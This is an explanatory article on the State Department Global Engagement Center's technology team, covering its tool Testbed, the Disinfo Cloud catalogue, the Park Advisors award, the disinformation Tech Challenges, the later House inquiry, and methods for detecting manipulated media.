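# The Global Engagement Center's Technology Testbed, Disinfo Cloud and Tech Challenges

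## The State Department office and its technology team

The Global Engagement Center (GEC) was the US State Department office that coordinated federal efforts against foreign propaganda and disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive) from 2016 to December 2024. Its mandate excluded domestic disinformation. From 2018, its Technology Engagement Team (TET) looked for commercial and academic tools to support this work. The team invited companies and research groups to demonstrate their products and tested some of them with other government offices, a process the GEC named the Testbed. It also listed several hundred tools on an online platform called Disinfo Cloud and ran international contests for prize money called the Tech Challenges. Park Advisors, a small Virginia company, did much of this work under a federal award.

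Two of the organizations funded through that award rate the reliability of news outlets, including American ones, and their part in the program later led to a House inquiry and a lawsuit. Much of the public detail about the TET comes from that inquiry. The House Committee on Small Business (2024) obtained internal emails, progress reports and award lists, and its staff used them to argue that the GEC had helped suppress lawful American speech. The documents they quote are valuable, but their interpretation presents only one side of the dispute.

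### From terrorist messaging to state propaganda

The GEC was the fourth in a line of State Department offices with roughly the same job. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), the line began in 2006 with the Counterterrorism Communication Center, which was followed by two offices with similar names. These offices responded to the messaging of terrorist groups. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13721, of March 14, 2016, kept this focus, directing the new center to lead government communications to foreign audiences that would weaken the influence of international terrorist organizations. The office's slides from that month, the State Department's *The Global Engagement Center* (2016), are about Da'esh, better known as ISIS.

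Congress expanded the GEC's mission nine months later. Section 1287 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, which Obama signed on December 23, 2016, required the center to "recognize, understand, expose, and counter" propaganda and disinformation from foreign states, which brought in Russia, China and Iran, as well as from non-state groups. The act also gave the center power to make grants and set it to terminate eight years after enactment.

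The same section allowed the GEC to spend the money only on countering "foreign propaganda and misinformation that threatens United States national security". It did not specify who could receive the funds, so an American company was eligible, or what the GEC should do about tools that work equally well on foreign and American speech. This second omission mattered because most of the products the House committee could identify monitored the whole internet. Committee staff read the limit strictly and faulted the GEC for having no "firewall" to keep federally supported tools from having effects in the United States.

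In August 2018 the defense act for fiscal 2019 widened the mandate again. Congress added "direct" and "integrate" to the earlier wording, "lead, synchronize, and coordinate". The 2016 text had covered efforts to undermine US national security interests, while the new text covered any foreign campaign aimed at "influencing" policy, security or stability in the United States or an allied or partner country. A campaign that only tries to influence policy is much easier to find than one that threatens national security. The act left the limit on funds unchanged.

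*Global Engagement Center* (Weed, 2017), a background note for Congress, mentioned several reports that the GEC had no access to its authorized funds in its first year under the new law. *Executing the Global Engagement Center's Mission* (Gabrielle, 2020), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Lea Gabrielle, then head of the GEC, put the base budget at about $20.2 million in fiscal 2016 and $55.3 million in fiscal 2018, plus $20 million that year from the Defense Department. But the inspectors who visited in late 2021 found that the GEC supported other agencies' work and did not lead it as the law required. Of its 167 staff, 117 were contractors. The inspectors attributed this to the office's limited hiring authority at the start, and they worried that contractors were making decisions that only government employees should make.

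The fullest history of the office is a 47-page study by Adele Ruppe and Vivian Walker, published in May 2024 for the US Advisory Commission on Public Diplomacy. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Latest Must-Reads in Public Diplomacy* (2024) recommended it as "deeply researched". The study stops at 2021. In a passage that the House committee quotes, Ruppe and Walker warned that many of the historical records no longer exist and that accounts of events conflict. Some of what happened in these years therefore probably can't be recovered.

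### How the technology team began

Around 2018, the GEC described itself as working in four areas, including science and technology. According to the State Department's *Global Engagement Center* web page from that time, the science and technology team studied target audiences and compared versions of the government's own messages to see which worked better. No one on the team was assigned to look for technology developed by others.

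On May 2, 2018, the GEC held a kickoff event for its Technology Series, and the participants agreed to give short demonstrations over the following six months. The announcement, which Yuma News Now carried, mentioned tools for detecting networks of automated accounts, for authenticating content with a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards) and for automating replies to propaganda. Heather Nauert, then acting under secretary of state, said the demonstrations would show other agencies how technology could "stem the spread of false narratives".

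One of these sessions took place on November 28, 2018, when State Department staff visited COSMOS, an academic research group in Arkansas. The researchers showed two of their own web tools, Blogtrackers and YouTubeTracker, for following propaganda on blogs and YouTube. COSMOS was one of 14 groups in the series. The sessions became known as Tech Demos. Gabrielle testified that by March 2020 the GEC had held 29 of them, covering more than 62 technologies.

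The TET developed around this series. It looked for tools through the demonstrations and later the contests, and tested them in short, structured experiments that matched a product to an office's practical problem. It also dealt with technology companies on the GEC's behalf, both the large social media platforms and the start-ups whose products it was testing. The inspectors criticized much of the GEC, but they thought this unit had built effective relationships with other agencies and with industry, and they singled out its use of market research to find possible vendors.

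Critics were troubled that the same small team both introduced disinformation-detection tools to outsiders and talked regularly with companies that decide what Americans can post.

### Contacts with the platforms

In a December 2021 email to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the TET said it had held "regular ongoing engagements" with Microsoft, Twitter, Facebook and Google since 2019. In December 2019 the GEC stationed a full-time liaison in Silicon Valley. According to the House Committee on Small Business, the team met Facebook's parent company, Meta, every month once the Biden administration had settled in, and Twitter every quarter from at least early 2021, with frequent emails in between.

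Internal Twitter emails from the first Trump administration show that the company was reluctant to work with the GEC, partly because its staff thought the GEC "more political" than the FBI and other agencies. In March 2021 the TET applied for a developer account, which lets a user collect Twitter data automatically. Twitter turned the application down, then reconsidered in less than a week after the GEC's acting coordinator, Daniel Kimmage, wrote to the company.

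The serious charge is that GEC staff flagged content to get it removed. Committee staff wrote that the emails they saw included cases in which the GEC submitted posts and accounts that it believed broke a platform's terms of service. Some belonged to individuals and some to businesses, "such as international media outlets". If the committee staff's account is right, the charge is true.

GEC officials described the relationship differently. In *Global Engagement Center leader talks disinformation, technology and reauthorization*, Carrie Goux, an acting deputy coordinator, told Heilweil and Johnson that the office exchanged information with companies about the methods of foreign actors, but said, "We do not tell them what to do." In FedScoop's *Can the Global Engagement Center make the case for itself?*, a State Department spokesperson said the GEC took active measures to keep data about Americans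 out of its searches. Both statements date from late 2024, when the office was trying to avoid closure, and both are in the present tense, so neither directly addresses emails from 2021.

In *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered claims that officials across the government had coerced platforms into removing posts. It upheld an injunction against the White House, the FBI and some others, but lifted it for the State Department. The judges found that State officials had met with the platforms to teach them about the "tools and techniques" of foreign propagandists, and that they generally did not flag content or suggest policy changes in those meetings. Lawfare treats this as strong evidence that the censorship theory is wrong. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not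 rule on the censorship claims.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The court, working from an early and incomplete record, described what generally happened in meetings, while the committee described emails. The same official could hold educational meetings and also report social media accounts. Reporting an account is also not the same as ordering its removal, since the platform still applies its own rules. Judging how far the practice went would require knowing how many reports the GEC sent, whether any concerned Americans, and what the platforms did with them. The committee's staff give no figures for any of this where they make the charge, and they called their own sample of emails "very limited".

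### The award to Park Advisors

In fiscal 2018 the GEC awarded more than $6 million to Park Capital Investment Group LLC to help the TET search for tools. The small firm, founded in 2014 and doing business as Park Advisors, was to help develop the Testbed, build Disinfo Cloud, organize the demonstrations and three international contests, and write research reports. The award's stated purpose was to "test and engineer novel technological solutions" to foreign propaganda and make them available quickly to the GEC and its partners.

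The award was a cooperative agreement. Federal agencies normally use contracts to buy things for their own use, and grants to support other people's projects, which the recipients mostly run themselves. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency stays substantially involved. Of the 39 awards the GEC made directly in fiscal 2018, 37 were cooperative agreements.

The recipient agrees to a statement of work, spends the money on that work and sends progress reports, which Park Advisors submitted quarterly. It can also pass part of the money, as subawards, to other organizations that do some of the work. These organizations answer primarily to the main recipient, and their subawards don't appear in a list of the agency's direct awards.

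The GEC may still have known where its money went. The State Department Office of Inspector General found that the GEC's cooperative agreements contained unusually demanding conditions, which gave it a say in approving subawards in advance and a right to review analytical tools after making the award. The inspectors objected on paperwork grounds and because department rules forbid an agency to use such terms to gain more control over a project. They were writing about the GEC's agreements in general and did not name Park Advisors, but if the same terms applied there, GEC staff would have had a chance to approve each subaward before the money was paid.

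The State Department gave the House committee a list of twelve subawards under the Park Advisors agreement:

| Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Babel Street | $250,000 |
| DROG ADTAC | $250,000 |
| Trend Micro Check | $175,000 |
| Atlantic Council | $150,000 |
| InVid/WeVerify | $100,000 |
| Global Disinformation Index | $100,000 |
| AIfluence | $83,000 |
| Congo Check | $83,000 |
| Sea Monster | $80,000 |
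| Cyabra | $75,000 |
| NewsGuard | $50,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | $50,000 |

The twelve recipients received a total of $1,446,000. Eight of them were winners of the three contests and received $746,000. The other $700,000 went to Babel Street, DROG, the Atlantic Council (a Washington think tank) and NewsGuard. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, the two rating organizations at the center of the later dispute, together received $150,000, about a tenth of the total.

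The total is more reliable than the individual amounts. For the three African prize winners, the committee's text gives different amounts from its own table. The text lists $100,000 each for Sea Monster and AIfluence and $50,000 for Congo Check, a total of $250,000, while the table's total for the three is $246,000. The list may also be incomplete. The committee complained that the department had left some subawards out of its records for GEC awards as a whole and had blacked out the names in others.

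Less than half of the award went to subawards. Together with the $1,179,000 spent on building Disinfo Cloud, they add up to $2,625,000, which leaves at least $3,375,000 for the rest of the work.

### The end of the GEC

The 2016 act's eight-year limit on the office ran out on December 23, 2024. By then the office had about 120 staff and a base budget of $61 million, and its renewal had become a partisan issue. In July 2024 three senior House Republicans wrote to the secretary of state that they had serious reservations about reauthorizing it. They cited lawsuits over the takedown of American posts and doubted that its grants achieved much. Mark Montgomery, a former policy director for the Senate Armed Services Committee who wanted the GEC to survive, also criticized it, telling FedScoop that it had "made a mistake a few years ago with who they did business with".

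The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) describes several proposals in Congress to extend the GEC. Proposals for the annual defense bill would have extended it through fiscal 2031, some only if the secretary of state certified that no grantee would engage in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress left them out of the final bill. On December 17, Representative Tom Cole introduced a stopgap spending measure with a one-year extension, but the House took no further action on it. The measure Congress enacted on December 21 contained no extension, and the GEC's authority lapsed on December 23.

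The State Department moved staff and work to a successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. The new office lasted less than four months. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the department was closing it.

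## How the testbed and Disinfo Cloud assessed tools

Park Advisors' main task under its award was to design the Testbed. A tool entered the process when the technology team came across it. It could then go through three stages of checking. The last was a trial in a working office, which most tools never reached. The team posted what it learned on Disinfo Cloud.

### Tech Demos

Tools could reach the Testbed through Tech Demos, which the GEC held every two weeks. According to The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, US agencies could use the Testbed to experiment with promising tools from these sessions. The team also used Disinfo Cloud to find companies for the demos. Users of the platform could suggest tools too, according to InfluenceWatch, a watchdog website critical of the program.

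Someone from the GEC opened each session, the company introduced itself and gave its presentation, and questions and discussion with the audience followed. The GEC encouraged participants to sign up for Disinfo Cloud. The series eventually featured more than 100 technologies, up from the 62 that Gabrielle had reported in March 2020.

The House Committee on Small Business lists some of the demonstrations. On November 20, 2019, Factal showed a service in which AI searches social media for news and journalists working around the clock verify what it finds. On June 30, 2021, Presage Security presented software that reads vital signs and tiny facial movements from ordinary video to infer emotions, including concealed ones. On November 30, 2022, AIfluence showed a system for running behavior-change campaigns through local influencers. Its audience came from the Defense and Justice Departments,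 the FBI, USAID and other agencies. Of these three products, only Factal's checks whether something is true. But the committee chose most of its examples because they monitor speech or biometric data, so they are not a fair sample of the series.

It is not entirely clear who could attend the Tech Demos. The State Department's web page described an audience of US government colleagues and foreign partners. Elvis Chan, an FBI agent who testified in the Missouri lawsuit, remembered GEC webinars that were open to the general public and aimed partly at social media companies, but these may not have been the Tech Demos. The Federalist's *Government Is Marketing Censorship Tools To Big Tech To Gag Conservatives* (2023) recounts that Chan went to only a couple, found the vendors' look at the content "surface-level" and did not think the technology useful to the FBI. This is one of the few outside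 opinions of the tools on record, though Chan was judging sales presentations and not test results.

Chan did not think the GEC was endorsing the products, but the team wrote in its own slides that the purpose of the demos was to "identify and advocate" for tools. A team that both advocates for products and grades them has some reason to grade generously, though no document made public so far shows that this team did.

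### The three stages

Christina Nemr, the director of Park Advisors, and Alexis Frisbie of the GEC explained the method at an online Army conference on July 21, 2020. The conference page, US Army Mad Scientist's *Weaponized Information*, lists both speakers under the GEC, although Nemr worked for Park Advisors, which held the award.

The fullest written account of Nemr's explanation comes from a critic, The Federalist's *Meet The Shadowy Group That Ran The Federal Government's Censorship Scheme* (2023). The outlet is itself a party to the dispute over the ratings, but what it reports about the procedure is plain description and fits the names that the House committee gives for the three stages:

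1. **Evaluation.** Nemr's team gathered everything it could find in public sources about the tool, including who made it and what technology it used, and wrote a report of one to three pages.
2. **Assessment.** The team asked the maker for a remote demonstration and more technical details, and wrote a report of 10 to 12 pages.
3. **Testing.** An office tried the tool on a problem of its own for six to eight weeks, and this stage also ended with a report.

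According to this account, the first two stages relied on what a company had published or was willing to show, and only the third applied the tool to a problem that someone else had set.

Each stage had nine criteria, a number the House Committee on Small Business took from the July 2020 talk. The text of the committee's report does not name the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much weight the team gave to accuracy compared with, for example, price, ease of use or who owned the company.

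An operational test started from a written proposal. An office could write to the technology team about what it needed, and the team would help it find a suitable tool or draft the proposal. The test then measured how well the tool performed against that proposal in what the State Department called "real operational" situations. This is a sensible way to find out whether an embassy should keep using a product, but it doesn't work well for comparing products, because two offices with different problems would run different tests.

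According to Nemr, the GEC paid vendors $25,000 to complete a test. If every vendor received this, payments for the 33 tools that reached the third stage would have totaled $825,000. But the State Department's list of subawards contains no payment of $25,000, and eight of its twelve recipients received subawards for winning the three international Tech Challenges. Park Advisors may have recorded the payments as purchases, which would not appear on a list of subawards, or some vendors may have taken part without pay.

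### How many tools got through

By the end of the project, Disinfo Cloud listed 366 tools. Of these, 33 reached operational testing, and 25 offices took part, including parts of the GEC and the Defense Department, embassies and foreign governments. Eight of the tests led to longer use. After some others, participants outside the GEC said they would like to keep the tool if they could find the money. These figures are Park Advisors' account of its own work, from its last quarterly report, which the House committee obtained.

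About 9% of the listed tools therefore got a real trial, and about a quarter of the trials continued. The second figure is less certain because the report counts tools in one place and tests in another. If two offices tested the same tool separately, there were more than 33 tests and a smaller share continued. "Longer use" is also vague and could mean a paid contract or a few more months of free access.

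Earlier figures were smaller. At an April 2021 event covered in Nextgov's *How State's Disinformation-Fighting Arm Uses Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Daniel Kimmage, then acting head of the GEC, said the center had reviewed more than 200 tools and tested 25 in more depth, and that partners were already using some of them.

| Date | Tools reviewed or listed | Tools tested | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
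| July 2020 | about 200 | not given | The Federalist |
| April 2021 | over 200 | 25 | Nextgov |
| December 10, 2021 | 365 | not given | House Committee on Small Business |
| End of project | 366 | 33 | House Committee on Small Business |

The catalogue seems to have barely grown for nine months and then added well over 100 tools in the next eight. The contests may partly explain the jump, since two of the three took place in 2021 and together the three found more than 110 tools. Or Kimmage may have used an old round number, or counted only the tools the team had reviewed, not those it had merely listed. In any case, testing did not keep pace. If Kimmage's "more in-depth testing" meant the third stage, only eight more tools reached it after April 2021.

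None of these numbers measures how well a tool worked. The GEC published no accuracy figures for the tools it tested, and it did not release the test reports or say which eight tests led to longer use. In 2024 the House committee, which had subpoenaed the department's records, still did not know the names of most of the companies and products in the Testbed.

An office assessing a tool that flags false content would want to know at least two error rates: how much disinformation the tool misses and how much ordinary content it flags by mistake. The second is easy to underrate. Suppose 1 post in 100 is disinformation, and a tool catches 95% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of everything else. Out of 10,000 posts, the tool flags 95 that are disinformation and 495 that are not, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. An analyst who reads every flagged post might still find the tool useful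 enough to keep, but a platform that automatically demoted flagged posts would mostly be demoting ordinary ones. An office's decision to continue a trial is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a social media company used the same product.

The lack of measurement extended beyond the technology team. The State Department's Office of Inspector General found that the GEC had not done the yearly program evaluations that department rules require. Most of the evaluations it did conduct concerned counterterrorism, which accounted for only two of its ten strategic objectives. The inspectors concluded that the center could not easily tell whether its programs worked.

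### Why companies hesitated

When Park Advisors and the GEC approached companies about a test, the companies mostly asked whether it would lead to a longer contract, and whether it was worth their time and money if it might not. The worry was reasonable, because a small company had to give a demonstration, answer technical questions and then support an unfamiliar customer for up to two months. The office might then like the product but have no budget for it, as evidently happened in several tests.

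The original approach had encouraged this, because the team collected tools first and then looked for problems to try them on. Park Advisors' progress reporting gave the Testbed's priority as "identifying challenges against which to test technologies". The GEC came to think it should first find an office with a relevant problem and money to spend, and only then bring in a company. By 2023 the department's web page described a Testbed that "solicits real challenges" from the US government, which suggests the GEC made the change. An earlier version of the page had also listed universities, private companies and technology vendors among the users.

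Staff of the House Committee on Small Business argued that if the GEC was looking for other organizations with budgets, it may have been finding tools for buyers who were not bound by its foreign-only mandate. The GEC did want other buyers, but Congress had told it to help federal agencies share technology and expertise, and there was little point in testing a tool that nobody could buy.

### The Disinfo Cloud platform

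Disinfo Cloud was mainly a searchable catalogue of the tools and the team's findings about them. The State Department advertised it as a "one-stop shop". Anyone could open the public page, which listed the categories of tools, while registered users had a password and could arrange to test the tools. A dashboard showed how many tools of each type there were and how many had reached each stage.

The catalogue included "social listening" programs, which track what people say about a subject across social media, and programs that monitor the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. It also covered advertising technology, fact-checking, educational games, systems for crowds of volunteers to assess or annotate web pages, and tools for authenticating media or assessing manipulated content. Another category was software for getting around internet censorship. This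 was a natural category for an office whose targets included the governments of China and Iran, though the committee's staff called it ironic.

Building the platform cost $1,179,000 of the Park Advisors award, according to the House Committee on Small Business, or roughly $3,200 for each tool listed. A State Department spokesperson had earlier said that about $300,000 was awarded in 2018 to manage the platform. The two amounts may cover different work, or the smaller one may have been a first installment.

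At first only people with military or other federal government email addresses could register. The GEC later let in private companies and was recruiting them by March 2020, when its Silicon Valley liaison, Samaruddin Stewart, wrote to LinkedIn offering details of how to get access. By December 10, 2021, the platform had 1,883 registered users, most of them from the State and Defense Departments and some from 36 foreign governments. By another count, the public page had 30,814 visitors. InfluenceWatch lists the Census Bureau and the Department of Agriculture among the American users, and Australia, Estonia, Britain and the European Union among the foreign ones. Registration is a weak measure of use, since a person who signed up after a Tech Demo and never came back counts the same as one who searched the catalogue every week.

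The platform also ran publicity through a Twitter account and, from December 2020, a weekly newsletter with news from the vendors. A series called "Spotlight" profiled individual tools, including NewsGuard's ratings of news outlets and Logically.AI, a service for monitoring harmful narratives online. Readers could easily have taken a profile on a government-funded site as a recommendation. But the dashboard counted tools at every stage of assessment, including the first, so a tool might be in the catalogue after only a few pages of desk research.

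The address, disinfocloud.com, also did not make it obvious that the site was the government's. The State Department's Office of Inspector General criticized the GEC for running two other platforms on ".com" addresses without approval, because visitors can recognize an official site by its ".gov" address.

### How the platform ended

The Park Advisors award ended around the end of 2021, and Nemr sent a farewell issue of the newsletter on December 21. Blackbird.AI, which sells AI for detecting online manipulation, then took over the platform. InfluenceWatch reports that the company marketed it to governments and businesses as a way to manage "perception and reputation". Neither InfluenceWatch nor the House committee gives the terms of the handover, so it is unclear how much of the publicly funded catalogue and assessments Blackbird.AI received.

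The GEC had meant to keep a site of its own, and its leaders had decided to move the work from Park Advisors to the center's staff, which meant building a replacement. Inspectors who reviewed the work between August 2021 and March 2022 found that the director of the technology division had taken on the project without a project plan. Department rules require a plan that sets out what a new system has to do, when it will be ready, who will pay for and staff it, and how it will meet security standards. The inspectors warned that without one the GEC would struggle with all of these. Staffing was particularly difficult because the center had no information technology employees and relied entirely on contractors to run its systems.

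In their September 2022 report, the inspectors recommended that the GEC write and carry out a plan. The GEC agreed and expected to finish by December 2022. In October 2022, ten months after the newsletter's farewell message, one of the GEC's technology advisers told the Army in an email that a successor called "Defeat Disinfo" was being planned.

The State Department OIG tracking page now lists the recommendation as "Closed Not Implemented", with no date or reason. The GEC ended in December 2024, which would be enough to explain the status, though the team may have given up on the replacement well before then.

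## The tech challenges and the search for tools that detect manipulated media

While the Testbed offered a company a trial and perhaps a customer, the Tech Challenges offered money to develop a product further. The GEC and its local partners invited entries, picked seven or eight finalists and had them demonstrate their tools live to a panel of judges, mostly government officials. Up to three winners shared $250,000 in grant money for work on their tools. In the three contests that Park Advisors helped run, the winners received the money as subawards.

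| Contest | Winner | Award | What the tool does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bristol, March 2019 | Semantic Visions | $250,000 | Monitors online news for signs of propaganda |
| Taiwan, February 2020 | Trend Micro | $175,000 | Checks messages on the LINE app |
| Taiwan, February 2020 | Cyabra | $75,000 | Finds fake accounts and deepfakes |
| Africa, April–May 2021 | Sea Monster | $100,000 (disputed) | Teaches through games, quizzes and animation |
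| Africa, April–May 2021 | AIfluence | $100,000 (disputed) | Runs campaigns through local influencers |
| Africa, April–May 2021 | Congo Check | $50,000 (disputed) | Sends fact-checks by text message |
| Paris, September 2021 | InVID/WeVerify | $100,000 | Helps users verify images and videos |
| Paris, September 2021 | Global Disinformation Index | $100,000 | Rates news sites for disinformation risk |
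| Paris, September 2021 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | $50,000 | Tracks online manipulation and harassment |

The House Committee on Small Business quotes two criteria from the Paris judges' instructions, an entrant's "track record" and its "substantive experience". Neither measures accuracy, and in a live demonstration the presenter usually chooses the examples.

### The four contests

The GEC held the first contest in Bristol, England, on March 7, 2019, with Britain's Cabinet Office and culture department. According to the UK government's *Semantic Visions wins $250,000 Tech Challenge to Combat Disinformation*, five officials, three of them from the GEC, judged the seven finalists. They considered how each product might help in six areas: content moderation, social media monitoring, authenticating information with a blockchain, checking who is behind an account, crowd-sourced fact-checking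 and media literacy. The six areas did not include detecting altered photos or videos, and the government's descriptions of the finalists' entries don't mention it.

Semantic Visions, a Czech company, won the full $250,000. According to the British government, the company's system collects about 90% of the world's online news in real time. It looks for unexpected events and trends to give officials early warning of a campaign. Park Advisors doesn't seem to have handled this award. The three contests it ran came later, and Semantic Visions is not on the State Department's list of Park Advisors' subawards.

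The second contest took place in Taipei on February 19 and 20, 2020. The GEC's partners were the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of an embassy there, and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. The finalists demonstrated their tools on the first day. On the second, technology companies, civic groups and journalists joined them for panels before the organizers announced the winners. Patricia Watts, who directed the GEC's technology team, told the audience that the center simply wanted to use "technology already widely available to the private sector". According to *Remarks by Patricia Watts* (Watts, 2020), four of the seven finalists had built tools for LINE, Taiwan's leading messaging app, or for Taiwan's large online discussion boards.

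Trend Micro's Dr. Message is a free service that aims to check the content of a LINE message, trace the path it took and let the user filter out disinformation. People choose to use it on their own messages, so few of the objections critics make to tools for platforms and advertisers apply. Cyabra, an Israeli company, searches the major social networks for fake accounts and for images or videos altered with deepfake techniques. It was the first winner to offer any detection of manipulated media. Taiwan News reported that Cyabra planned to spend its $75,000 on research and development. Trend Micro's team was already working with Taiwan's criminal investigators against fraud and hoped to find partners for similar work on disinformation.

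The Africa contest took place online in two sessions, on April 28–29 and May 11–12, 2021, according to VC4A's *U.S. – Africa Tech Challenge*. The partners included the European Union, USAID, Twitter and Ushahidi, a Kenyan company that makes crowd-mapping software. The call for entries published by TechCabal mentioned a broad range of threats, including terrorist recruitment. But the House committee says the contest was about vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 disinformation, and the winners' later work was about vaccines.

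None of the three winners analyzes images. Lighthouse, a platform from the Cape Town company Sea Monster, teaches people about COVID-19 through games and quizzes. Business Report's *Sea Monster awarded R1.4m to develop their idea to combat Covid-19 misinformation* explains that the company designed it to run on basic smartphones without using much data. Congo Check sends free fact-checks to its registered users by text message. AIfluence uses language-analysis software to study an audience and find "micro-influencers", people with small but trusting followings, who then spread a campaign's message. HapaKenya's *Kenyan team among the US Africa Tech Challenge finalists* (2021) describes both Congo Check and AIfluence.

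The State Department's subaward list splits the Africa money differently from the committee's text, with $80,000 for Sea Monster and $83,000 for each of the other two. The Sunday Tribune's *SEA MONSTER WINS R1.4M TO DEVELOP GAMES TO COMBAT COVID MISINFORMATION* (2021) reported at the time that Sea Monster would get $100,000. This matches the committee's text, whose total also equals the advertised prize fund. The text therefore probably gives the amounts that the GEC announced, and the list gives those that Park Advisors later paid or recorded. This would not explain why Congo Check's share rose by $33,000 while the other two shares fell.

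The committee also objected to an unsuccessful application from Code for Africa, a journalism and technology network, which wrote that Russia was spreading disinformation among Africans as a "backdoor" to influence African Americans. Committee staff said that targeting foreign speech because of its effect on Americans violated the GEC's international mandate. This is a strange reading of the law, because Congress had told the GEC to counter foreign propaganda that threatens US national security or tries to influence American policy, and a Russian campaign aimed at Americans through Africa could well qualify.

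The last of the four contests, in Paris, was for tools for use in Britain and the European Economic Area. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates influence campaigns, co-hosted it. Eight finalists presented to eleven judges on September 29 and 30, 2021, mostly before a closed audience. DFRLab's *US Paris Tech Challenge* (2021) lists NATO, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and British and Danish government offices among the collaborators.

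The Global Disinformation Index said it would use its award from the European contest to recognize hostile narratives in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, according to the Safety Tech Innovation Network's *The U.S-Paris Tech Challenge*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, had entered with CASM Technology and their joint monitoring system, Beam. The institute used its award to look for signs that governments were manipulating Wikipedia, and its researchers interviewed members of the Wikipedia community for the project.

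The GEC kept using the tech challenge format after the Park Advisors award ended. In September 2024 it took part in a contest in Tanzania that drew more than 100 entries. The U.S. Embassy in Tanzania's *Three Winners Announced at the United States (U.S.)-Tanzania Tech Challenge* (2024) lists awards of $100,000, $80,000 and $70,000, again totaling $250,000.

### What the prize money achieved

In its last quarterly report, Park Advisors wrote that the eight winners of its three contests had used the money to expand what they could offer the GEC and "other end users, including civil society". Like this statement, most of the evidence shows that the winners did some work, but not whether the work reduced the reach of any propaganda.

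The Africa winners have the most work to show. They ran two campaigns to improve people's feelings about COVID-19 vaccines and "drive uptake", using local influencers and civic groups. The GEC concluded that influencers could be useful in such campaigns. The House committee had Park Advisors' report and the GEC's summary of its work for 2021, but it gives no figures on the campaigns' reach or their effect on vaccination. The campaigns were also closer to public health promotion than to the GEC's job of exposing foreign propaganda.

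Carrie Goux, the GEC official whom Heilweil and Johnson interviewed in late 2024, defended the office's general lack of such evidence by asking, "how do you measure something that doesn't happen?" That is a fair question about a foreign influence campaign that the GEC might have disrupted, but a weaker excuse for a vaccine campaign, because the organizers could have surveyed people before and after it or compared vaccination rates in places with and without it.

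Some winners probably gained as much from the publicity as from the money. The GEC promoted the Paris winners in its newsletters and in an October 2021 meeting with Google and YouTube. Cyabra gave a Tech Demo two months after winning in Taiwan, and InVID/WeVerify gave one on November 3, 2021, five weeks after the Paris challenge.

### How InVID/WeVerify checks an image or video

InVID/WeVerify, an open-source browser plug-in, was the Paris winner most directly relevant to manipulated media. Suppose a journalist finds a video that supposedly shows an attack from that morning. The plug-in can split the video into still frames and send them to image search engines, which may turn up the same footage from years earlier. If the search finds nothing, the journalist can check the file's metadata (such as the date and camera model), enlarge parts of a frame, or apply filters that highlight areas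 where the compression looks different, which can be a sign of editing. None of these steps is conclusive by itself, so the journalist still has to interpret the results.

The news agency Agence France-Presse, the Greek research center CERTH, the University of Sheffield and the software company Ontotext made the plug-in. They told the Safety Tech Innovation Network that more than 50,000 journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers were using it around the time of the award. They planned to spend the $100,000 on a deepfake detector, support for the messaging service Telegram, translation into more languages, better text analysis and a larger database for warning people about content that fact-checkers have already debunked.

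The $100,000 was a small sum for so many features, and the GEC was not the main funder. The plug-in came out of two European Union projects that ran from 2016 to 2021, and a third, vera.ai, began in September 2022, according to AFP's *Artificial Intelligence versus Disinformation*. This makes it difficult to attribute any particular feature to the American money.

The older search functions probably matter more in everyday use than the deepfake detector. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined about 152,000 posts on X to which users had attached notes calling an image or video misleading. The researchers, who work at CERTH, one of the plug-in's makers, classified 60% of the images and 76% of the videos as genuine material with a misleading caption, and only 16% of the images and 13% of the videos as AI-generated. A perfect deepfake detector would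 report that the miscaptioned ones were real, which might reassure the user, while an image search could reveal where they came from.

### Detection and provenance

A deepfake detector needs only the file, not the cooperation of whoever made it, which is a great advantage against a hostile government. Developers train the detector on large numbers of real and generated images until it picks up small statistical traces that the generators leave behind. It then estimates how likely it is that a new image is fake. The estimate can be wrong, and the traces change whenever someone releases a new generator.

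Provenance tools depend on a record that starts when someone creates the content. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed history to the file, and anyone can later check whether the history is intact and matches the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group led by the software company Adobe, promotes this approach. The House committee lists the group among the presenters at a Tech Demo in August 2022. The GEC was already interested in the general idea, since its first demonstrations in 2018 and the Bristol contest had both included authentication with a blockchain.

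A valid record can show that a photo came from a certain camera on a certain day, but not that the caption is true. Viewers can infer even less from a missing record, because most genuine photos don't have one and a propagandist has no reason to add one. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that labeling schemes may backfire if people start to trust anything without a warning label.

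AI companies can also put an invisible watermark in the images their models produce, but this only helps with images made after the company starts doing it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) covers 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 posted on social media. Only 36 carried the watermark, SynthID, because OpenAI was still introducing it. None of the 145 pictures posted from April 21 to 24, 2026, had it, while 13 of the 18 posted on April 25 did.

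### The GEC's own work on synthetic media

On May 27, 2021, GEC staff met the video-calling company Zoom and told it about the Testbed. According to the GEC's notes, which the House committee obtained, they raised the possibility of using detection tools to find AI-written text in Zoom's chat, or AI-made photos uploaded as profile pictures or backgrounds. The notes contain nothing about fake faces or voices in the calls themselves, which now seem a more obvious danger. Zoom said that it did not proactively scan meetings but might do so in the future. The committee does not report any further action on the suggestion. If Zoom had adopted it, the tools would have scanned private conversations, many of them between Americans, so the committee had reason to be uneasy.

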